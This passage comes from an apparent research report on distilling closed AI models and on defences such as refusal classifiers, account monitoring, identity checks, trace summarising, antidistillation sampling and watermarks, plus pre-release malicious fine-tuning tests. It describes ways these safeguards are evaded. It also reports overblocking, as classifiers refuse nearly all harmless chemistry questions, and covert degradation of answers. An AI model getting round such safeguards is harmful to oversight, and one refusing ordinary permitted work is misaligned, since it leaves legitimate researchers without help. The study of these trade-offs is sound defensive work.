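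Collecting recorded runs of cyber agents would be easier to notice, because each run takes many exchanges and many runs fail. The teacher models in CTF-Dojo made at most about 7,900 attempts to produce a training set of 486 runs. If each attempt took 5 to 15 turns, as most of the successful ones did, and each turn counted as one exchange, the total would be about 40,000 to 120,000 exchanges. The upper figure approaches the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

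## Filtering requests and watching accounts at the closed model

To stop someone from collecting a few thousand harmless-looking answers, a provider can train its model to refuse, screen requests and answers with classifiers, watch each account over time, compare accounts, or check who its users are. These defences differ mainly in how much the provider knows when it decides, from the content of one conversation to a customer's verified identity.

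### What refusals prevent

A model's refusals depend on the current conversation. It normally has no record of the user's last thousand questions, and a question about making a harmless compound gives it no reason to refuse. Refusals can therefore keep harmful answers out of a training set, but they can't keep out harmless ones.

In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry study, the student recovered 50.9% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when trained on harmful answers and 33.7% when trained on permitted ones, so withholding the harmful answers cut the gain by about a third. This comparison probably understates the value of refusals. The researchers removed all harmful examples that mentioned a chemical on the exam, but a real adversary would have kept those examples. Without refusals, an adversary also wouldn't need a student, because Claude would answer the harmful questions directly. But a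 better teacher can outweigh the reduction, since the student gained more from Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers than from the older model's harmful ones.

### Classifiers and the cost of blocking harmless questions

A provider can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, and can choose how cautious to make it. But a classifier that checks a single harmless exchange has nothing to flag. It can keep the answer from someone collecting training data only by blocking the whole subject.

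Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a demonstration system that Anthropic had built to prevent help with chemical weapons. Few attempts to break it had succeeded in thousands of hours of trying. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, so 5,000 questions would produce about four answers. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. But a student model trained on answers the system did permit recovered 49.0% of the gap, about as much as one trained on an unguarded model's answers (47.2%).

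The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. Anthropic's researchers had measured a rate of 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA. The harmless questions in the chemistry study asked how to make compounds, which is much closer than the GPQA questions to what the system was meant to block.

If a provider permits harmless chemistry questions, a collector can still use the answers to train a considerably better student model. Blocking nearly all such questions deprives chemists and chemistry students of help with ordinary work, and a determined collector may still get enough answers.

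Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of them flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model.

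Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reduced these switches by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Blocking these fields while allowing everyday health questions is sensible if biology resembles chemistry, where the student model learned much more from harmless material close to the target than from material in other fields.

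Switching to a weaker model inconveniences legitimate users less than a refusal does and gives a collector a worse teacher, but the replacement is still a strong model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5 and flagged cyber questions to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications. Both are newer than Claude 4 Opus, the best teacher reported in the chemistry study, so a collector who received only their answers would probably still have a better teacher than that study used.

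Anthropic's evidence for the strength of its classifiers comes from tests of jailbreaking, which someone collecting harmless answers doesn't need to do. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The detection rate of the distillation classifier would be more relevant, but the announcement doesn't give it.

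### Watching one account over time

A provider can also judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues tested this with simulated users, some of whom had split harmful tasks into innocent-looking questions. The system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history of 10 to 400, and a language model judged the user from those. Keeping only the latest requests worked less well, because ordinary questions displaced earlier suspicious ones.

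They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. An AUC doesn't correspond to a single detection rate, because a provider can always catch more misuse by accepting more false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, however, the detection rate $d$ at a false-alarm rate $f$ is

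$$d = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last two columns of the table use this formula, so they are rough conversions and not measurements.

| What the detector judged | Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms (%) | Detection at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.60 | 2 | 10 |
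| Single requests | Llama Guard trained on this kind of misuse | 0.76 | 9 | 26 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | The same trained Llama Guard | 0.79 | 12 | 31 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 21 | 45 |

Looking at all of a user's requests together helped considerably with the larger model and only slightly with the smaller one. False alarms rose for every detector when most of a harmful user's requests were ordinary.

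Performance on a real service could be better or worse. The harmless requests in the experiment came from WMDP questions, which also concern hazardous subjects, so they were harder to tell from misuse than most customers' requests would be. But the classifier that picked out suspicious requests had trained on examples of the same misuse, which a provider wouldn't have for a new method.

Collecting training data is harder to recognise than splitting a task. The pieces of a split task add up to something harmful, while the whole collection in the chemistry study was still thousands of harmless procedures. A provider with a complete record could tell that someone was building a dataset, but not what it was for. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people also use each of the common collection methods for benign purposes, such as grading another model's answers.

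Monitoring over time also requires the provider to keep customers' data. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let customers keep the records on their own systems, with automated monitoring running there.

### How many flagged accounts would be real collectors

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people if collectors are rare. If a share $\pi$ of accounts belongs to collectors, then the share of flagged accounts that are real collectors is

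$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to collectors, and all 100 are among 5,000 accounts that ask large numbers of technical chemistry questions. These numbers and the stronger detector in the table are invented. The weaker detector roughly matches the best performance in the previous table.

| Accounts screened | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Collectors flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Real collectors among those flagged (%) |
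|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 49,995 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 245 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 49 | 65 |

Screening a narrower group helps more than doubling the detection rate. But the last two rows use the same false-alarm rate for both groups, which is optimistic because legitimate chemists ask much the same questions as a collector. If the stronger detector flagged 20% of these chemists, that would be 980 innocent accounts, and only 8% of all flagged accounts would belong to collectors.

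How accurate a flag has to be depends on what the provider does with flagged accounts. Banning 245 customers to stop 45 collectors would be hard to defend. Asking all 290 to verify their identity, or giving them a weaker model until they do, might be acceptable.

### Comparing accounts and companies

Large collectors spread their requests over many accounts, so each account may look unremarkable. Providers can link the accounts through details largely unrelated to the questions. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also says that a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary by itself, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

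Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop distillation spread across many accounts. Anthropic found that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

A provider normally sees only its own traffic, while a collector may use several companies' models. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This should work best against a large operation that reuses its accounts and infrastructure. If a small team asks a few thousand questions from one genuine account, there are no other accounts to link to it.

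The opposite problem occurs when many people use one account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The virologists had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic found this case, but outsiders can't tell how many similar ones it missed.

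### Identity checks and access programmes

When a provider can't tell from a request whether it is legitimate, the provider can check who is asking. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest restricting scientific capabilities to vetted users, or adopting "know your customer" checks like those banks use. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this for sensitive cyber work.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it added two tiers, Blue and Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

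| Programme | Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic | Defense | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as responding to attacks and confirming reported flaws |
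| Anthropic | Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and developing the tools for this |
| Anthropic | Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan and a physical security key and to pass an identity check, which includes a government ID according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details. Red Team applicants also need evidence such as professional certifications. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. It reviews Specialized applications with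 the American government.

Anthropic's Mythos models are available only through programmes of this kind. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave the first version to a small group of defenders in April. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations. In June, an American export-control order temporarily suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams can now apply for the current version through the cyber programme, and life scientists can apply through a separate one.

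The case for such programmes is that they let a provider keep strict safeguards for the public without denying defenders and medical researchers its best models. OpenAI argues that safeguards should become stricter as models improve, while legitimate defenders get faster access. Verification also makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user can't simply open another account under an invented name.

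An identity check can't show what someone will do with the model's answers. An approved account might be more useful to a dishonest collector, because the model refuses fewer requests. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's identity check for API customers verified the organisation, not each user. Anthropic's newer rules limit the number of users on its two higher tiers and generally require data retention. With separate permission, approved firms may do security work for clients, but their staff must review the results and clients never see the model's raw output, which would prevent a client from collecting it as training data.

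These programmes protect against distillation only if the provider also blocks related harmless material for users outside them. Fable's restrictions on molecular design partly do this. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets all users review code and patch known flaws, so someone could collect those answers and train a student model on them without applying to a programme.

### The researchers who are shut out

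Under Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, restrictions should fall mainly on people who need much of the same knowledge as an attacker, and users' complaints fit this. Fable 5's launch drew an immediate backlash from researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complained that the system slowed every exchange and sometimes blocked completely harmless requests. Another user said that scientists in small laboratories often pay for personal accounts because they can't get enterprise access.

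A few forum posts can't show how common these problems are, but the companies' own rules confirm some of them. Individuals can't apply for either company's higher cyber tiers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. This may be a reasonable precaution, but it can exclude an honest applicant who can't fix the problem.

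Strict safeguards also make a model harder to study. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did withdraw covert limits on using the model for AI research after researchers objected (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

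Access has come more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models and had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences programme. That programme now takes applications. If a small university laboratory could complete the application process as easily as a drug company, much of the objection would disappear without any change to the classifiers.

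## Making outputs less useful for training

A provider can also keep answering everyone but change its answers so that a student model learns less from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions:

$$A_{\text{student}}(\text{original}) - A_{\text{student}}(\text{altered}) > \delta$$

$$A_{\text{teacher}}(\text{original}) - A_{\text{teacher}}(\text{altered}) \le \varepsilon$$

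Here $A$ is accuracy on a test, $\delta$ is a large margin and $\varepsilon$ is a small one. The alteration should greatly lower the student's accuracy while barely lowering the teacher's.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The most common defence is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace, which is valuable training data. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. All three return a summary of the reasoning along with the unchanged final answer. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest.

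Agents also write notes between tool calls, and Anthropic calls these notes connector text. A smaller Claude model shortens and rewrites any note of 50 to 500 tokens, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report.

Replacing full traces with summaries can also make it harder for users to tell where an answer went wrong or whether an agent misunderstood its task, because a summary may leave out the step that matters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports action against distillation but accepts that it leaves users less able to see what the model is doing. Summaries reportedly have the side benefit of keeping models from revealing passwords and access keys.

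Javaheri and colleagues measured how hiding a teacher model's full reasoning traces affects the student. They began with an open-weight teacher, so they had its full traces for comparison. A Llama student with 3 billion weights learned less from summaries and answers alone. After reinforcement learning, however, it did about as well on hard mathematics problems as a student trained on the full traces, and both did better than a student trained without distillation. Researchers have sometimes recovered hidden traces from commercial models, and a comparison using recovered traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini gave similar results.

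This fits the earlier point that distillation can supply the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. A summary only has to contain enough to get the student model started. But the experiments covered only mathematics and student models of up to 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning also needs checkable answers, so the result is more relevant to cyber skills than to laboratory biology.

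Hiding traces would have made little difference in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry study, because the students there learned from finished answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make a model's reasoning traces bad training material. As the teacher model generates each token, the method raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a collector will use, so it estimates the harm on a small stand-in model whose weights it has.

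The probability of choosing token $v$ next is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes normally. The added term $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much worse the stand-in would do on a chosen task after a small training step on $v$.

Calculating this directly would mean training the stand-in on every token in the vocabulary and repeating the whole test each time. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's weights and $\ell$ its loss, a measure of its errors on the task. For a very small training step, and apart from a constant factor,

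$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_{\theta}(v)$$

This product measures how fast the errors grow when training makes $v$ more likely. It also measures how fast $v$ becomes more likely when the weights move towards more errors, which is much easier to calculate. The provider makes two copies of the stand-in, shifts one a small distance $s$ towards more errors and the other the same distance towards fewer, and compares their probabilities:

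$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{better}}(v)}{2s}$$

Running each copy once gives the value for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 50% and another 40%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.5 for the second token and zero for all others. At a temperature of 1, the second token's probability rises to about 52%, making it the most likely. A token that started at 0.01% would stay below 0.02% with the same bonus. At moderate settings, the teacher therefore still mostly writes things it might have written anyway.

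On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary student scored up to 52%. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered its accuracy by about 4% but left the student at 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to as little as 40% for the same loss of teacher accuracy. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in, so the provider doesn't have to guess the collector's model correctly.

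A 4% drop is still a large loss for a company whose customers compare models closely. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said in a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* that it was "not a practical approach yet by any means". The text can also become visibly strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows traces that contain random words or repeat one character over and over.

### How well the defence has held up

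Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, repeated the test with the same three models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They compared a student that trained on all the traces equally with an adaptive one that gave more weight to the most useful traces. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

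$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(v)^{1-\gamma} \, p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)^{\gamma}$$

This steers the teacher away from text to which it assigns a much higher probability than the stand-in does, because such text probably contains what a student has yet to learn. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the mixing.

| Test | Defence | Teacher (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to write a trace |
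|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Mixed probabilities | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Mixed probabilities | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly the same as the teacher's drop. It also nearly tripled the teacher's generation time. On MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell very little, but the adaptive student also kept most of its accuracy.

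Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the reported loss of student accuracy could shrink from about 40% to a few percent, depending on what they assumed about the collector. In one case, they reasonably assumed that the collector would ask again as often as an honest user would need to when the defence spoils an answer. The student then recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the defence's stronger settings.

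Reinforcement learning weakened this defence as well. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The students started out behind, but at the first two settings they caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to sell.

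Other defences target the structure of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that spoiling the sentences where a trace changes direction harmed students much more than spoiling random sentences. Similarly, Li, Cao and colleagues found that students tolerated false digits but gained nothing from shuffled steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) has the teacher write in an unhelpful style, for example by first discussing an unrelated subject. This method needs no stand-in, but users who see the trace have to read the digression too.

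A defence can also fail to protect a skill its designers didn't have in mind. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tested a defence that retrains the teacher's final layer and found that it had little effect on copying a model's ability to grade answers.

Most tests of these defences assume a collector who makes no attempt to adapt, so a defence that passes them may still fail against a skilled team. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, makes this assumption deliberately, on the grounds that a defence that fails against a naive collector will also fail against a better one.

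### Tests on biology and cyber skill

The academic evaluations mostly use mathematics, along with some general knowledge, conversation and ordinary programming. Anthropic's own testing is the exception, as it also covered biology and cyber skill. According to ai.rud.is, the company fine-tuned models on records of real use, with and without its summarising defences. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains on programming and cyber tests, but had mixed results in biology. Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

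The difference may arise because an agent's notes between commands show how it works through a task, which is much of what a student model needs to learn for cyber work. In biology, more of the value may be in the facts and procedures in the final answer, which summarising doesn't change. The blog gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large either effect was.

Anthropic also counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves a model on high-risk tests. The student models trained on chemistry improved significantly with about a tenth as many examples. An agent's transcript can be far longer than one chemistry answer, but a defence designed around the 10,000-transcript threshold may still miss a small team that wants a single skill.

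Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied equally to all answers can stop distillation, because a researcher and someone collecting training data may need the same steps of a proof. They think it is more sensible to restrict particular subjects, and cite an Anthropic report that Fable 5's cyber safeguards stopped a rival's attempt to distil cyber skills.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

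A provider can try to detect distillation after it happens by watermarking its model's outputs. In one common watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division at each point in the text. The teacher samples green tokens slightly more often than usual. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may learn the same bias.

To test a suspected student, the provider has it write $N$ tokens and counts the green ones, $G$. If a share $g$ of the tokens would be green by chance, the test statistic is

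$$z = \frac{G - gN}{\sqrt{N g (1-g)}}$$

Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, and 52% of the student's tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, $z$ is about 1.3, which a model not trained on the provider's outputs would reach about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, which such a model would reach about one time in 30,000. These figures treat the tokens as independent, which is only roughly true. Still, a provider can detect even a faint preference in an open-weight model, because it can download the model and generate as much text as it needs.

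*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) makes the preference easier for a student to learn. It uses the adjusted probabilities of antidistillation sampling with a different added term:

$$\Delta(v) = p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is green}] - g_{\text{stand-in}}\bigr)$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and $g_{\text{stand-in}}$ is the total probability the stand-in assigns to green tokens. The term is positive for green tokens, negative for red ones, and largest for tokens the stand-in was already likely to choose. In tests on mathematics, conversation and programming, this method gave stronger evidence of copying than the ordinary watermark at the same text quality. However, rephrasing the text often removes patterns of this kind.

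A fingerprint could help settle disputes such as the one over Kimi K3, but it would not show how much the open model gained from the closed model's answers. It also would not prove that the developer collected those answers itself, since they may have come from ordinary web pages.

Evidence of copying also comes late, because a provider can test an open-weight model only once it is available, and by then other people may have copies. Proof could support a lawsuit or sanctions against a company, and the threat of either might deter some developers. But the provider can't use it to recall the weights or remove a dangerous skill from them, and it is of little use against an anonymous team.

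### Altering answers for suspected collectors

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. This spares most customers the drawbacks of a general defence. Leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, suggests that the company has tried something related. Libon and colleagues describe a feature that silently adds fake tools to the model's instructions in some sessions.

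The harm falls on people the provider wrongly suspects. In the earlier hypothetical example of the chemistry accounts, the weaker detector flagged about five innocent customers for every collector. If the provider secretly made answers worse for every flagged account, the innocent customers could waste weeks on a procedure that doesn't work or install a software patch that leaves the flaw open. They couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know their answers had been made worse.

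Those who collect outputs to train models may be better at noticing altered answers than a student or a small laboratory, who may trust a single answer without checking it. The advisory says that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

False answers would probably work best against collectors in biology and chemistry, where answers are hard to check. But that difficulty also affects honest users, so secret errors harm them most in these same fields.

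Openly switching a suspected user to a weaker model does less damage than secretly giving them wrong answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* makes a similar distinction. It accepts Fable 5's frustrating but visible biology and cyber filters but criticises its safeguards against AI development. Telling users about the switch warns a real collector, who may then try another account. But it also lets an innocent customer verify their identity or go elsewhere, and nobody acts on an answer the provider has deliberately made wrong.

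## Adding distillation to the tests before an open release

Once an open-weight model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor users' accounts or change the model's answers, so it has to judge before release what other people could turn the model into. Many developers have tested only the version they release and reported how often it refuses harmful requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. A few have retrained their own model as an attacker might, a practice called malicious fine-tuning. These tests could also include distillation from a closed model, but so far they barely have.

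### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch.

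The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on web searching and specialist questions, and the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

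OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the level it calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI mainly compared the two versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. It used a helpful-only o3 for biology and the ordinary o3 for cybersecurity, where the ordinary model refused only 0.7% of the time.

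In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer.

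The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the rise could easily be chance, and o3 still did better. In five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model misjudged time limits or gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

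OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. Its comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the others.

### How much of it was distillation

The helpful-only o3 represented what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. If a student can't outperform its teacher, o3's performance is also an upper limit for a student trained on its answers. This argument is reasonable for o3, although students sometimes outperform their teachers. But o3 was not the strongest possible teacher, and the limit doesn't apply to a student trained on ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as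 High in biology, and GPT-5 came out in the same month as gpt-oss.

The biology training also used output from a closed model, o3. The team had o3 insert errors into published laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Using o3 to write exercises is different from training a student model to reproduce o3's answers.

The closest thing to a real distillation test was a brief cybersecurity experiment. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on an internal o3 precursor's successful runs at some of the training exercises. They also tried having gpt-oss reword the runs in its own style first, in case the teacher's phrasing was the obstacle. Neither version of the training helped. The researchers don't describe a similar experiment in biology, where it would have mattered more because gpt-oss was closer to the High level.

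This result is surprising given the later cyber studies, in which a 32B student gained about 10 percentage points from 486 recorded runs and OpenAegis gained 28.5. The students' starting points probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it had less to gain from training on another agent's runs. The tests also differed, and OpenAegis's gain may be partly due to overlap between its training tasks and CyberGym. OpenAI's experiment shows that one set of runs from one teacher didn't help one well-trained student, but it is weak evidence that better or more varied runs wouldn't have helped.

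A model that already works well as an agent can still gain a lot of cyber skill from further training. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the development of working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. It also solved 130 of 869 attack tasks in another set, with six hours for each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The card doesn't attribute these gains to distillation, so they don't measure what a teacher model adds, but they suggest that OpenAI's small cyber gain is a poor guide to how much skill training can add.

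### What the outside reviewers could ask for

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed. Across all outside reviewers, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. OpenAI added the exercises with planted errors to the training after METR asked for material closer to an important protocol test.

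OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to explain clearly what results would qualify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much better the retrained gpt-oss would have had to perform for OpenAI to withhold it.

OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. That would have left little time for a careful distillation study in biology. OpenAI also didn't ask METR whether the model would be dangerous if used by someone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. A large company that distilled a closed model and published the result would also have been outside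 the review's scope.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft.

### What other open releases tested

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Inkling, a 975-billion-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has since become another example. The company released Inkling-Small two weeks later.

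Thinking Machines tested both models itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and used fine-tuning to make versions that complied with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and performed much like existing open models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but its published account describes only removing refusals, not training on a stronger teacher's answers. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise refers to "refusal-suppressed variants" meant to show the model's latent capability.

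Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but not what it could learn from a stronger model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, Inkling scored 54.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, according to the model card. Training Inkling on Fable 5's answers might close part of that gap, and the tests Thinking Machines describes wouldn't measure that gain. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase included data generated by open models such as Kimi K2.5, so the company had already used a form of distillation itself.

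The Inkling tests are hard to judge in more detail because the company's account gives no scores for the modified versions. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model first in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. The model card lists cyber scores for the model as shipped but describes no tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version. According to the dates given by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became public.

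In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for worst-case tests before release. It lists distillation, along with pruning and merging models, as a way to remove a model's safeguards, but doesn't cover distillation as a way to add a dangerous skill. Its instructions to developers do include assessing the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and a test with a stronger teacher model would fit that instruction.

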